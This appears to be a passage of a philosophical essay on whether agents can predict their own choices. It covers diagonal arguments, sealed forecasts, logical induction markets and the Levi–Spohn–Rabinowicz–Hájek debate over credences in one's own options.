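A programmer can't fix a method by listing its failures as exceptions. Adding a do-nothing line to g gives a program with a different number but the same behaviour, and the original method is wrong about that program too. There are infinitely many such variants, so no finite list covers them. A cleverer repair might cover them all, but it would create a new method with its own contrary decider. Still, Lloyd reports that better algorithms can keep lowering the failure rate.

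Because Ismael's box reads whatever forecast it receives, a single box defeats every predictor that has to report to it, including the two trivial programs. The diagonal argument doesn't require the predictor to report its forecast, but it needs a different contrary decider for each prediction method.

A predictor can also avoid errors by sometimes giving no answer. Lloyd writes that a decider must at times either answer wrongly or honestly reply "I don't know." An agent could search for a proof of what it will do, announce its decision only if it finds one in time, and otherwise make no forecast. If its proofs are sound and announcing the result doesn't change the choice, it will never be wrong, though it will fail to predict some of its decisions.

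Lloyd seems to forget this in the test that gives his paper its title. The test has four questions for anyone who wonders whether they have free will. Are you a decider? Do you decide by a process that a computer could simulate in principle? Can you model, at least partially, your own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can you predict your own decisions beforehand? If you answer yes to all four, Lloyd writes, "you are lying."

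A computationally universal decider that answers yes to the last question is wrong if the question means "Can you predict all of your decisions?", though someone who hasn't met the diagonal argument could say yes sincerely. A yes can easily be true if the question means "Can you predict some of them?" For example, an agent that can simulate any program may be right that it will take a $10 bill over a $5 bill when no note is attached. Lloyd, paraphrasing Abraham Lincoln, says that you can predict what all deciders will decide some of the time.

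Lloyd's own lunches are a good counterexample. He recalls going for years to a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. Lloyd tells the story to show that other people can find a choice obvious even when the person making it doesn't. But his wife was presumably relying on his past orders, which he had access to as well, and nothing in the halting problem prevented him from using them to make the same prediction.

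### Forecasts the agent never sees

An outside predictor can keep the agent from defying a forecast by hiding it until the agent has chosen. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Scott Aaronson suggests that Alice could write down what Bob will choose and seal it in an envelope for him to open after he has chosen. She could also send him the forecast in a coded form that commits her to it, then give him the key afterwards. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would probably change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing the forecasts in advance would.

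Besides being kept from seeing the forecast in the sealed envelope, Bob must be unable to work it out before he chooses, since Scriven's chooser defeats forecasts without seeing them. The deadline argument helps Alice by showing that Bob has no general method for computing such forecasts within his own time limit, while Alice needs only slightly more computing power than he has.

Part of the agent could also keep a forecast hidden from the part that decides. Rummens (2022) observes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor can compute the right answer and store it in memory as a correct physical record. The predictor can't reveal that answer to a defiant agent without making it false. Similarly, a program could have one module that makes its choices and another that writes forecasts of them to a log the choosing module never reads. If the forecasting module runs fast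 enough, and the choosing module can't reproduce its work in time, the log could be right about every choice the program makes by its deadline.

So a predictor inside the agent could always be right, but it is doubtful that this would make the agent certain of its decision. The module that deliberates has no more information about the outcome than Bob has with the envelope lying on the table. If the programmer lets the module read the log, the forecasts will stay correct only as long as it doesn't respond by choosing something else.

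Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* considers a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. One of its subjects is a rebel who, when he sees a prediction about himself, does the predicted action only if the machine gave it a probability below 50%. The machine is still 99% accurate about him as long as he doesn't see its predictions. But if researchers ask it what he will do after seeing its prediction, no answer it could give puts the higher probability on what he then does.

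Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true: one process always predicts accurately, another always does something different from what it reads in a prediction, and the two can run together. People respond to the halting problem by giving up the first assumption. They usually respond to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller sets out to kill their own grandfather, by giving up the second and supposing that something will stop the traveller. Askell thinks that giving up the second may also be defensible for self-prediction. A person who has formed an intention may be unable to avoid forming an accurate belief about what they are going to do, in which case they could never defy their own prediction.

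The argument supports Askell's thesis that a free agent isn't always predictable, if freedom includes being able to defy a forecast one has read. But the same difficulty arises with a box with two lights, so freedom isn't its cause. A free agent can also be predictable. Rummens and Cuypers describe someone who hears a forecast that they will help a neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, sees no good reason not to, and helps. The forecast was right, and it is hard to see how that made the helper less free.

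### Two broader claims from 2025

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent can't, in every environment, calculate how far ahead it can predict. The argument starts from chaotic systems, in which small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If ε is the initial error, δ the largest error the agent can tolerate, λ the rate of growth and C a constant, then predictions fail after a time of about

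T(ε) = (1/λ) · log(δ / Cε)

Suppose λ is 1 per day, C is 1, and the initial error is a millionth of the tolerable error. Predictions then stay within the tolerable error for about 14 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 7 more days.

Ganguly combines this with the halting problem and Gödel's theorems to argue that no agent can verify its own maximum horizon in all cases. Ganguly gives a proof sketch and explicitly claims no new incompleteness result. The argument concerns how far ahead an agent can predict something, such as the weather, and whether it can know that limit. This has little bearing on whether the agent can know which bill it will take.

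In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács claims that self-prediction is "objectively impossible" for a physical agent. In the main example, Peter's brain works as mechanically as a computer. He has all the data and laws needed to calculate his future decision, and he reads the result on a monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so the data he used are now incomplete. If he adds the new information and calculates again, reading the new result changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter's data can never keep up with these changes.

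But the example shows only that the prediction may go out of date. Takács writes that it "can immediately become obsolete" once Peter reads it, and concludes that Peter could not predict with certainty what he will do. As with MacKay's super-scientist, a change in Peter's brain need not change his choice. If the monitor shows "ten" and Peter still prefers $10 to $5, the recalculation will also return "ten," and so will the next one.

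Takács also relies on the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who derives the paradox from the halting problem. In the passage Takács quotes, Gijsbers concludes that a predictor "will not, in general, be able to predict" a system's behaviour. Takács summarises this as the claim that no deterministic system can ever be predicted and that every attempt at self-prediction must fail. But in a theorem of this kind, "not in general" means "not always." For example, an agent whose only rule is to take the larger of two bills in plain view is deterministic, and its prediction that it will take the larger one is correct.

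## How confident can a limited reasoner become about its own output?

A defiant agent can falsify any firm forecast it reads, but an agent that is still deliberating doesn't have to make one. It can think it 50% or 90% likely that it will take envelope A, and revise that probability as it reasons. However, it can't use ordinary probability theory to choose the starting probability, because a fully coherent reasoner already gives probability 1 to the output of every program that halts.

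The betting argument for the probability rules has the same consequence. Suppose the agent's credence in taking envelope A is 0.5, so it will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it takes A. A bookmaker who has computed the digit of pi knows which envelope the agent will take. The bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent if it will take A and sells it one if it will take B. Either way the agent loses 50 cents, although 0.5 was a sensible credence for someone who hadn't computed the digit. The bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the agent doesn't, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, so the agent would have to know every logical fact to be safe from every bookmaker.

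Ian Hacking and others proposed letting a reasoner break the rules of probability until it has proved the relevant implication. This permits uncertainty but doesn't settle what the reasoner's credence should be before then. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues instead require only that a reasoner's credences be safe from betting strategies that a program can compute quickly.

### A market in sentences

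The reasoner's credences are prices in a market. On each "day," or stage of reasoning, it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything provable in at most n characters from the standard axioms for whole numbers.

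Each trader is a program that reads the day's number and the price history, then places orders to buy or sell shares. A trader is efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. It exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the theorem prover hasn't yet ruled out.

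Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves this on day 30, the trader has risked at most $15 and from then on gains 50 cents a day without limit. This trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives each one a budget, and combines them into a single large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The trader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. The algorithm can always find these prices because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change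 in price can't flip a trader from buying a large number of shares to selling them.

A trader can correct the prices without knowing which sentences are true. If "I will take A" costs 40 cents and "I will take B" costs 50 cents, and the agent must take exactly one envelope, a trader can buy both shares for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1. The two prices must therefore come to total about $1, long before anything settles which envelope the agent will take. A limited reasoner can in this way become confident that it will take exactly one of its options without knowing which.

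Suppose that an agent's credences form a logical inductor and that its decision procedure always finishes. For each n, let φₙ be the sentence "on day n this agent chooses *a*." This sentence must be quick to write down, but the choice may be very slow to compute, in which case the theorem prover confirms or refutes the sentence long after day n. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the agent's credence in φₙ on day n. How Pₙ(φₙ) behaves as n grows depends on the kind of choices the agent makes.

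### Choices that follow a pattern

Say the agent faces a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day and always takes the ten, but reaches that choice by a roundabout procedure that takes twice as long each day. Its credence that it will take the ten then tends to 1:

lim Pₙ(φₙ) = 1

To see why, suppose the price kept falling to 95 cents or less. A trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the choice, collect $1, and repeat. It would never have more than 95 cents at risk and would gain at least 5 cents each time. Since no efficient trader can keep profiting from a logical inductor forever at limited risk, the price can fall that low only finitely many times. The same argument works for 99 cents, or any other price below $1.

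The agent's choice can vary from day to day. It might take the left-hand bill on even days and the right-hand one on odd days, or follow any other rule that a program can apply in polynomial time. Its credence in the choice the rule picks will tend to 1.

This lets the agent predict its choice earlier than it could by running its own procedure. Even if confirming the choice for day n takes until day 2ⁿ, the agent is nearly sure of it by day n, once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked conjectures that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. After enough had turned out to be true, Hardy could trust later ones even when their proofs were far beyond him.

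Running the procedure may prove, for each particular day, that the agent takes the ten, even if it is impossible to prove that the agent does so every day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence settles at some value below 1. The agent's credence in each day's choice would then tend to 1, but its credence that it takes the ten every day would settle below 1.

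Claims about habits can be harder still. Taking the five once would refute "I will always take the ten," but no finite record could verify or refute "there is a day after which I always take the ten." *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) deals with sentences of this form and explains why checking them over longer and longer periods doesn't work. An agent that alternates between the bills forever would pass every such check that ended on a day when it took the ten, because the record would end with at least one day on which it took nothing else. A single choice with a deadline is much easier to bet on, because the bet pays out by a known time.

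### Choices that look random

Suppose the agent gets a new pair of envelopes every day, and a digit of pi determines which one holds the $10. The positions of these digits grow so quickly that no efficient trader can compute the digits in time. If A holds the $10 when the digit is even, the agent's credence that it will take A tends to 0.5. If A holds the $10 unless the digit is a 7, its credence tends to 0.9.

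This relies on the digits' looking random to the traders. More exactly, suppose that no efficient method can pick out an endless series of days on which the agent takes A more or less often, in the long run, than a fraction p of the time. The method may use the market's own prices as a guide. For any sequence of choices like this,

lim Pₙ(φₙ) = p

If p is 0.9 and the price keeps falling to 85 cents, a trader can buy a share each time it does. About nine in ten of these shares will pay $1, for an average gain of 5 cents a share, so the price can't keep falling that low indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues assume, as most people would, that the remote digits of pi look random in this sense, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

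Once the agent has worked out a given digit, its credence in the corresponding choice goes to 0 or 1. The 0.9 credence describes only what the agent can know before then, but it is still useful because about 90% of the choices it applies to will be for envelope A.

A good reasoner's record can look bad when its choices are linked. Suppose one digit of pi settles the agent's first choice, another settles its next 10 choices, another the next 100, and so on. The tenth digit then settles a billion choices, all in the same direction. An agent that can't work out that digit should give each of those choices a credence of 0.5, but it will see either a billion successes or none. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence like this to show why checking credences against frequencies can mislead.

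An agent that observes its own choices can predict them better, because the first choice in each run reveals the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues also have a theorem for this kind of situation. If a fast program can determine how each earlier case turned out before the next prediction is due, the average difference between the agent's credences and the truth tends to zero.

### Choices that defy the credence

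An agent could read its own credence that it will take the ten, then take the ten if that credence is below 0.8 and the five otherwise. A credence of 1 would be wrong because the agent would take the five, and a credence of 0 would be wrong because it would take the ten.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar situation with a brain scanner. A friend has a very precise scanner that can read your beliefs, and asks how likely you think the following claim is: at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%. If you become very confident that the claim is true, your probability is above 80%, which makes the claim false. If you become fairly confident that it is false, your probability is below 80%, which makes it true. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability moves so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will find it on, and you think it is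 about 80% likely to find it below.

A logical inductor ends up in the same position. If a share in "I will take the ten" costs 70 cents, the agent will take the ten and the share will pay $1, so traders buy and the price rises. If it costs 90 cents, the agent will take the five and the share will pay nothing, so traders sell and the price falls. For any threshold p that is a fraction strictly between 0 and 1, if φₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(φₙ) < p, then

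lim Pₙ(φₙ) = p

The continuity condition requires each trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so between the prices at which a trader buys and those at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Without this condition, a trader could buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at 80 cents or more, and no price would stop it from trading. The market price is very slightly below 80 cents on some days and at or slightly above it on others, in a way that no efficient trader can predict. The proportion of days on which the agent takes the ten keeps returning to about 80%.

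So a defiant agent can still have a reasonable credence about its choice. This is consistent with the proof that no predictor is always right, because a credence of 0.8 is not a prediction of a particular bill. The agent also need not be very uncertain. With a threshold of 0.999, its credence would tend to 0.999, and over the long run it would have good reason to expect to choose the ten, though a doubt of one in a thousand would always remain.

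### Knowing one's credences without knowing one's choice

An agent can respond to its own credence only if it has access to it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns its own present credences to within an error that shrinks towards zero. If the agent's credence in taking the ten stays at 0.72 day after day, the agent becomes almost sure that this credence lies between 0.7 and 0.75.

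The theorem guarantees nothing about values right at the edge of a range, which is where the defiant agent's credence ends up. That agent can be almost sure that its credence is between 0.79 and 0.81. But to know which bill it will take, it would have to know whether its credence is below 0.8, and its credence on that question is itself about 0.8. The agent with the envelopes also knows its credence but not its choice, for a simpler reason. It can be almost sure that its credence in taking A is about 0.5, but that doesn't indicate which envelope is fuller.

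According to one theorem, an agent's credence today comes to match the credence it expects, on average, to have later. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, it would already have a reason to be more confident today. For example, suppose the agent expects to have worked out the digit by some later day, and thinks its credence in taking A is equally likely to be near 0 or near 1 by then. Its credence today should be about 0.5.

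A reasoner may distrust its future beliefs even if its present credence equals the average credence it expects to hold later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same theory, describes a reasoner that expects to learn whether a sentence is true and then react insanely, giving it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. If the reasoner's present credence is 0.5, its expected future credence is also 0.5, even though it expects its later belief to be wrong either way.

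A stronger theorem rules this out. Put roughly, with φ for the sentence in question, it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The left side is the agent's present credence in φ on the supposition that its later credence in φ will be above p. The sign ≳ means that this is at least p, up to an error that vanishes over time. For example, the agent may currently think it unlikely that it will take the ten, but on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of taking it, its present credence should be at least 95%. A formal proof system can't provide a comparable assurance about its own output, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that can express enough arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true.

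Defiant choices make the word "roughly" necessary. Suppose the agent will take the ten only if its later credence in doing so is below 0.8. If it learns now that this later credence will be exactly 0.8, it can work out that it will take the five, so its credence in the ten should drop to almost 0. If it learns only that the later credence will be extremely close to 0.8, either above or below, its credence in the ten should be about 0.8. In the exact theorem, the present agent therefore has only limited-precision access to its later credences, as Garrabrant and colleagues explain.

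An agent can trust its later credences completely and still have no idea what it will do. It can use the theorem to determine how much weight to give a later credence of 95%, but not to predict whether it will ever have that credence.

### One decision on one day

These results give very little help to someone who wants to know how sure to be about a single decision, such as which wine they will choose tonight. Almost all of them describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they hold however bad the credences are on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. In their example, every price is set to 0 on day 23, so the criterion guarantees nothing about the credences for a decision made that day.

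There is also no general way to find out how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin, and return a day after which the credence stays within that margin of 1. You could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also looking for a later day on which the credence was still too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, but no program can decide provability in general. A rule for how long to wait might still exist for the choices of one simple agent, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't supply one.

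Prices are fractions from 0 to 1, including both ends, and a programmer could set the price of "I will take the five" to exactly 1 on day 23 without breaking the criterion. Exact extremes are routine in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. Each day it calculates prices for finitely many sentences and leaves all the others at 0, so a sentence it hasn't priced yet and the negation of that sentence can both have a price of 0.

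Prices of 0 and 1 mean much less here than probabilities of 0 and 1 do in ordinary probability theory, where a reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule can never move away from them. A logical inductor can have a price of 1 today and 0.6 tomorrow. A price of 1 is therefore weaker than the absolute certainty that Levi describes, and it can be wrong. The inductor is only guaranteed to correct such mistakes eventually.

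In the limit, the agent is right to be certain about a single choice. The theorem prover eventually proves what a halting procedure outputs, so the agent's credence in each choice converges to 0 or 1. But the proof may arrive only after the agent has finished computing what it will do. Before then, the theorems justify credences that approach 1 for choices that follow a pattern, though they don't identify a day on which the agent would be entitled to raise its credence to exactly 1. The agent would need a proof to be entitled to certainty at a finite stage, however high its credence.

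### Later work on logical uncertainty

Logical induction produces credences but doesn't make decisions or choose which questions to think about. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to rational choice by agents that can't carry out every relevant computation. They point out that assuming an agent can do so is unrealistic and also leads to contradictions when the agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent. Games are the standard example, because the other players try to predict what the agent will do. For games between agents that are rational in their sense, they prove which strategies the agents can converge to, which is again a result about the long run.

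The basic account of credence hasn't changed much since 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, restates the same criterion as "one answer" to the problem and applies it to an agent predicting whether another will cooperate. Simple programs of this kind search for a proof of cooperation and either find one within their budget or don't. A logical inductor would give them a credence to use in the meantime.

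For a single decision, a different line of work looks more promising. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want a program that immediately gives a best guess about any one mathematical quantity and revises it as people point out relevant arguments. The program would mainly work by treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. Suppose an agent will accept a job if and only if the salary and the commute both pass its tests, and it gives each a 70% chance of passing. It would first estimate a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that it will accept. If it then notices that the best-paid jobs also have the shortest commutes, it should raise the estimate.

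Nobody has such a program yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have and know of no method that has them all. They also show that this kind of reasoning can reach probability 1 and be wrong. If the method treats "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as unrelated, it gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The estimate accounts for chance in where the primes fall, but not for a connection the reasoner failed to notice.

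## Does deliberating exclude certainty about what one will choose?

A limited reasoner can assign a probability to its own next choice and revise it as it thinks. Some philosophers hold that an agent that is still deciding should have no such probability. Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Rabinowicz finds two theses behind it. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of its options, and the strong thesis is that it doesn't assign them any probabilities at all. The weak thesis allows a diner who is still choosing to think it 70% likely that they will order red wine, but the strong thesis doesn't.

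The weak thesis has had many supporters, including the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. Fewer people accept the strong thesis. *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977) gives two arguments for it, and Levi says that Spohn and Teddy Seidenfeld pushed him into accepting it.

In Levi's version of the weak thesis, the agent must treat each option as a serious possibility, so it can't be absolutely certain of its choice but may have credence 1 in it. The distinction between certainty and credence 1 matters mainly when there are infinitely many options. An agent that thinks them all equally likely has to give each one probability 0, although it will choose one of them.

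The strong thesis reaches further than it seems to at first. It covers only unconditional probabilities, so the diner may still think a headache 80% likely after red wine and 20% likely after white. But if the diner also has a credence in waking up with a headache, the three numbers together fix a credence in ordering red. Spohn gives the general formula, which here becomes

P(red) = (P(headache) − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2)

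A diner who thinks a headache 50% likely must therefore think ordering red 50% likely. A diner who has no credence about ordering red must also have none about getting a headache, or about anything else whose probability depends on the wine. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Under the strong thesis, he can't have a credence about whether his wife will worry. Spohn and Levi both accept this consequence.

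### An argument against certainty alone

One argument for the weak thesis rules out only certainty about one's choice, not lesser degrees of confidence. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill is sure that it won't take the five. Levi thinks that taking the five is then no longer an option for the agent, even if it still could, because an option has to be compatible with everything the agent fully believes. An agent that is certain of one act therefore has only one option and nothing to deliberate about. If it is only 99% sure of taking the ten, taking the five is still a serious possibility, so the argument doesn't apply.

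Hájek objects to this use of "option" because a diner who is certain of choosing red can still order white, and could even order a shot of petrol if the restaurant served it. Rabinowicz reports a subtler objection from the philosopher Erik Carlson. An agent may be sure that it won't do something only because it is sure that it won't think about doing it. For example, someone can be certain that they won't resign today because they have no plans to consider it, yet believe that they might well resign if they considered it. Resigning still seems to be an option for them. A more plausible rule is that an act stops being an option when the agent believes it wouldn't perform the act even if it deliberated about it.

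Carlson's rule considerably weakens the argument. Certainty about a choice makes deliberation pointless only if the agent believes that deliberating couldn't change the choice. An agent may believe this about the two bills, but agents don't believe it about every choice they feel sure of.

### Levi's bet

Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Suppose an agent must choose between act *a*, which is worth 10 to it, and act *b*, which is worth 5. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays 1 if the agent chooses *a*. The agent can combine either act with buying or refusing the bet, so it has four options. If the bet costs 0.90, the options are worth the following amounts.

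| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choose *a* | 10 + 1 − 0.90 = 10.10 | 10 |
| Choose *b* | 5 − 0.90 = 4.10 | 5 |

The best option is to choose *a* and buy the bet. This is still true at a price of 0.99, when the combination is worth 10.01. At 1.05 it is worth only 9.95, and the agent does better to choose *a* without the bet. The highest price worth paying is therefore 1, the full amount that the bet pays, so the agent's fair betting rate for *a* is 1. The argument then goes as follows:

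1. If an agent has credences for its options, they equal its fair betting rates.
2. The fair betting rate for *a* is 1, so the agent is certain that it will choose *a*.
3. An act that the agent is certain it won't choose isn't an option, so *b* isn't an option.
4. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent's options never include an act that its principles of choice would reject.
5. But principles of choice are supposed to reject some options.

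Levi avoids the conflict by denying that a deliberating agent has credences about which option it will choose. The argument also applies to ties. If *a* and *b* are both worth 10 and a third act *c* is worth 5, the agent would pay up to 1 for a bet that pays 1 if it chooses either *a* or *b*. The agent is then certain that it will not choose *c*, so *c* is no longer an option.

This argument uses certainty as an intermediate step, but it is meant to rule out every probability an agent might assign to its own choice. If bets measure credence, the bets of an agent described as 60% confident of choosing *a* will show a credence of 1 instead.

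Levi needs absolute certainty in step 2, since credence 1 alone would leave *b* a serious possibility. He infers it from the fair price being exactly 1 rather than infinitesimally less. This inference is too quick, because on the usual account of betting, an agent would also pay the full stake for a bet that the share of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin settles at one half, and Levi calls that only "almost" certainty. A better reason is that an agent that buys the bet on *a* and chooses *a* can't lose, while someone who bets on the coin conceivably could.

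Hájek disputes several other steps. He doesn't think a rational agent has to be certain of choosing rationally, because its evidence about its own rationality is never conclusive. When the moment comes, the agent might choose irrationally or not choose at all. Even an agent that is sure of choosing rationally may not know which option is rational, as with the two envelopes. This is easy to miss in Levi's example, because the agent knows the values 10 and 5 from the start.

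Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the best option at once. But then, as Hájek says, the thesis should be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

Hájek also points out that Levi's argument doesn't apply when all the options are equally good, since principles of choice then rule out none of them. A diner who likes both wines equally might toss a fair coin, and should then be 50% confident of ordering red. A defender of the thesis could say that the diner has stopped deliberating by the time the coin is in the air. Even so, the argument gives the diner no reason to give up that credence.

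### Does the bet measure belief?

Rabinowicz objects that Levi has priced the bet together with choosing *a*, rather than the bet on its own. The table shows that the agent would accept the two together, but it doesn't follow that the agent should buy the bet considered on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate at the same time, but shouldn't accelerate if they doubt that they will change lanes. Suppose the agent thinks it only 80% likely that it will choose *a* after buying the bet. Considered on its own, buying the bet for 0.90 has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, so the agent should refuse it. The most the agent should pay is 0.80, which equals its credence that it will choose *a*.

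Levi replies that his example rules out this doubt. Buying the bet and choosing *a* is a single option, and an agent can't regard something as an option unless it is sure that it will do it if it chooses to. If the agent considers the bet separately, it is treating the choice between *a* and *b* as outside its control, and its only options are to buy the bet or refuse it. Levi allows the agent a credence in *a* in that case, because it isn't deliberating about *a*.

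This is a fair defence of the table but not of step 1. Because an agent that can choose *a* at will can make sure it wins the bet, it would pay almost the full stake no matter how likely it had thought *a* was beforehand.

Levi's answer to another of Rabinowicz's objections has the same weakness. Rabinowicz supposes that *a* and *b* are equally good. By Levi's method, the agent would pay up to 1 for a bet on either act if the bookmaker offered only that bet. It would then be certain of choosing each, which is absurd. Levi agrees, and says that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets. That is true if the agent has to buy both. But if each act is worth 10 and the bookmaker offers only a bet on *b*, at 0.90, the agent can choose *b*, buy the bet and end up with 10.10, by the same arithmetic as in Levi's own example.

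In his version of the betting argument, Spohn observes that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the net gain, not the odds. In the original example, where *a* is worth 10 and *b* is worth 5, the agent will switch to *b* for any net gain above 5. If a bet costs 14 and pays 20 when the agent chooses *b*, the net gain is 6, so the agent should buy it and choose *b*, for a total of 11. A bet that costs 1.40 and pays 2 offers the same odds, but the net gain is only 0.60, so the agent should refuse it and choose *a*. The agent therefore has no fixed betting rate for *b*, and Spohn concludes that it has no credence in *b* either.

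But the example can equally be a reason to stop treating these prices as credences. By the same reasoning, the agent would pay up to 995 for a bet that pays 1,000 if it chooses *b*, a betting rate of 0.995. Its rate for *a* is 1, and no agent can coherently be certain of *a* and 99.5% confident of *b*.

Rabinowicz and Hájek both draw this conclusion. Hájek gives the example of being very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he were offered a million dollars to do so, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself at 5 a.m. pounding the pillow in a panic. His confidence without the offer is still real, even though the offer would reduce it.

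Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain how the strong thesis depends on linking credence to betting. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey defined a degree of belief by the gambles a person would accept. But a gamble on the agent's own present choice only adds a prize to one of the agent's options. The agent's response shows how much it wants the prize, not how likely it thought the act was. So in Ramsey's system, deliberating agents have no credences in their options, and the strong thesis is true. Liu and Price add that the system is easy to extend. An agent could carry a phone with an assistant that estimates what the agent will do, and a theorist could count those estimates as the agent's credences wherever Ramsey's method gives none.

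Rabinowicz describes a deal that could, in principle, measure an agent's credence in its own act without changing it. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on *a* before it learns whether it must buy or sell the bet. Since it has no idea which side it will be on, the deal gives it no extra reason to choose *a* or to avoid it. Suppose the agent's credence in *a* is 0.7 and the bet pays 1. At a price of 0.60, it would gain 0.10 on average by buying but lose 0.10 on average by selling. At 0.70, it would break even on average either way. If it judges the deal by the worse of the two sides, it will agree only at 0.70, so the price reveals its credence.

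Rabinowicz admits that an agent would rarely be so ignorant about which side it will be on. The rule of judging by the worse side is also disputable, and under Levi's own rule for such cases the agent would reject the deal. But the deal at least shows that a credence in one's own act can still be connected to some bets.

### Probabilities with nothing to do

An agent could avoid Levi's argument by keeping credences for its options but refusing to bet according to them. Levi grants that this would be coherent. He doesn't even think it contradictory for an agent to see itself as always having just one option, but he objects that principles of choice would then have no use. If the agent keeps those principles useful by ignoring its credences in its options when it works out what anything is worth, Levi sees no purpose for those credences.

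Spohn argues for their uselessness without mentioning bets. An agent chooses the act it likes most, whatever the probability that it will choose it. In the standard formula, the value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s, a)

where *s* ranges over the ways things might turn out, P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given the act, and U measures how much the agent would like the result. The probability of *a* itself doesn't appear, just as Wei Dai's formula for a program S doesn't use the probability of S's output. With the two bills, the ten comes out ahead whether the agent thinks it 99% or 1% likely that it will take it. This argument concerns every probability equally, since 0.5 does no more work in the formula than 1 does.

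People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter," which seems to assign a probability to an act. Spohn thinks the speaker is saying that they are unlikely to face a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as a heatwave, a sudden change in fashion, or an offer of 1,000 marks. He considers the remark out of place when the speaker is deciding whether to wear shorts.

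Spohn's interpretation works well for agents that always do what is best, but less well for someone who expects to give in to temptation. A dieter who says "I'll probably eat the cake" isn't predicting that eating the cake will be best.

Rabinowicz replies that even if these probabilities are useless, that is no reason to get rid of them. In the morning, the diner may have good evidence that they will order red, and opening the wine list does not undermine that evidence. He also finds uses for them. If an option looks unattractive and the agent is unlikely to take it, the agent can save effort by thinking about it less. A traveller may want to avoid Death, who is waiting in one of two towns and is good at predicting where people go. The more the traveller leans towards one town, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better the other town looks. This wavering is hard to describe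 without letting the traveller's probabilities for the two choices change. Spohn answered, in correspondence with Rabinowicz, that Rabinowicz was treating decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate in these examples, which Spohn thinks it is not.

Hájek thinks credences mainly serve to represent uncertainty, and a deliberating agent is plainly uncertain what it will do. He borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. In the standard theory, how much an agent would like an event it can't influence, such as sunshine tomorrow, makes no difference to its choice, but nobody concludes from this that people have no preferences about the weather.

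Some of the uses that Hájek finds within decision theory and game theory are more convincing than others:

- Jeffrey's decision theory defines P(s | a) as P(s and a) divided by P(a), which requires a probability for the act. But Spohn rejects Jeffrey's theory for exactly that reason. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could have the conditional probability without the other two, and Hájek himself prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic.
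- In a correlated equilibrium, players base their choices on a signal, much as drivers do at a traffic light. In the usual presentation, everyone knows every player's probabilities for each act, including their own.
- In a trembling-hand equilibrium, each player allows a tiny probability that someone, possibly themselves, will make a move by accident. A slip of the hand isn't a choice, so this seems compatible with the strong thesis.
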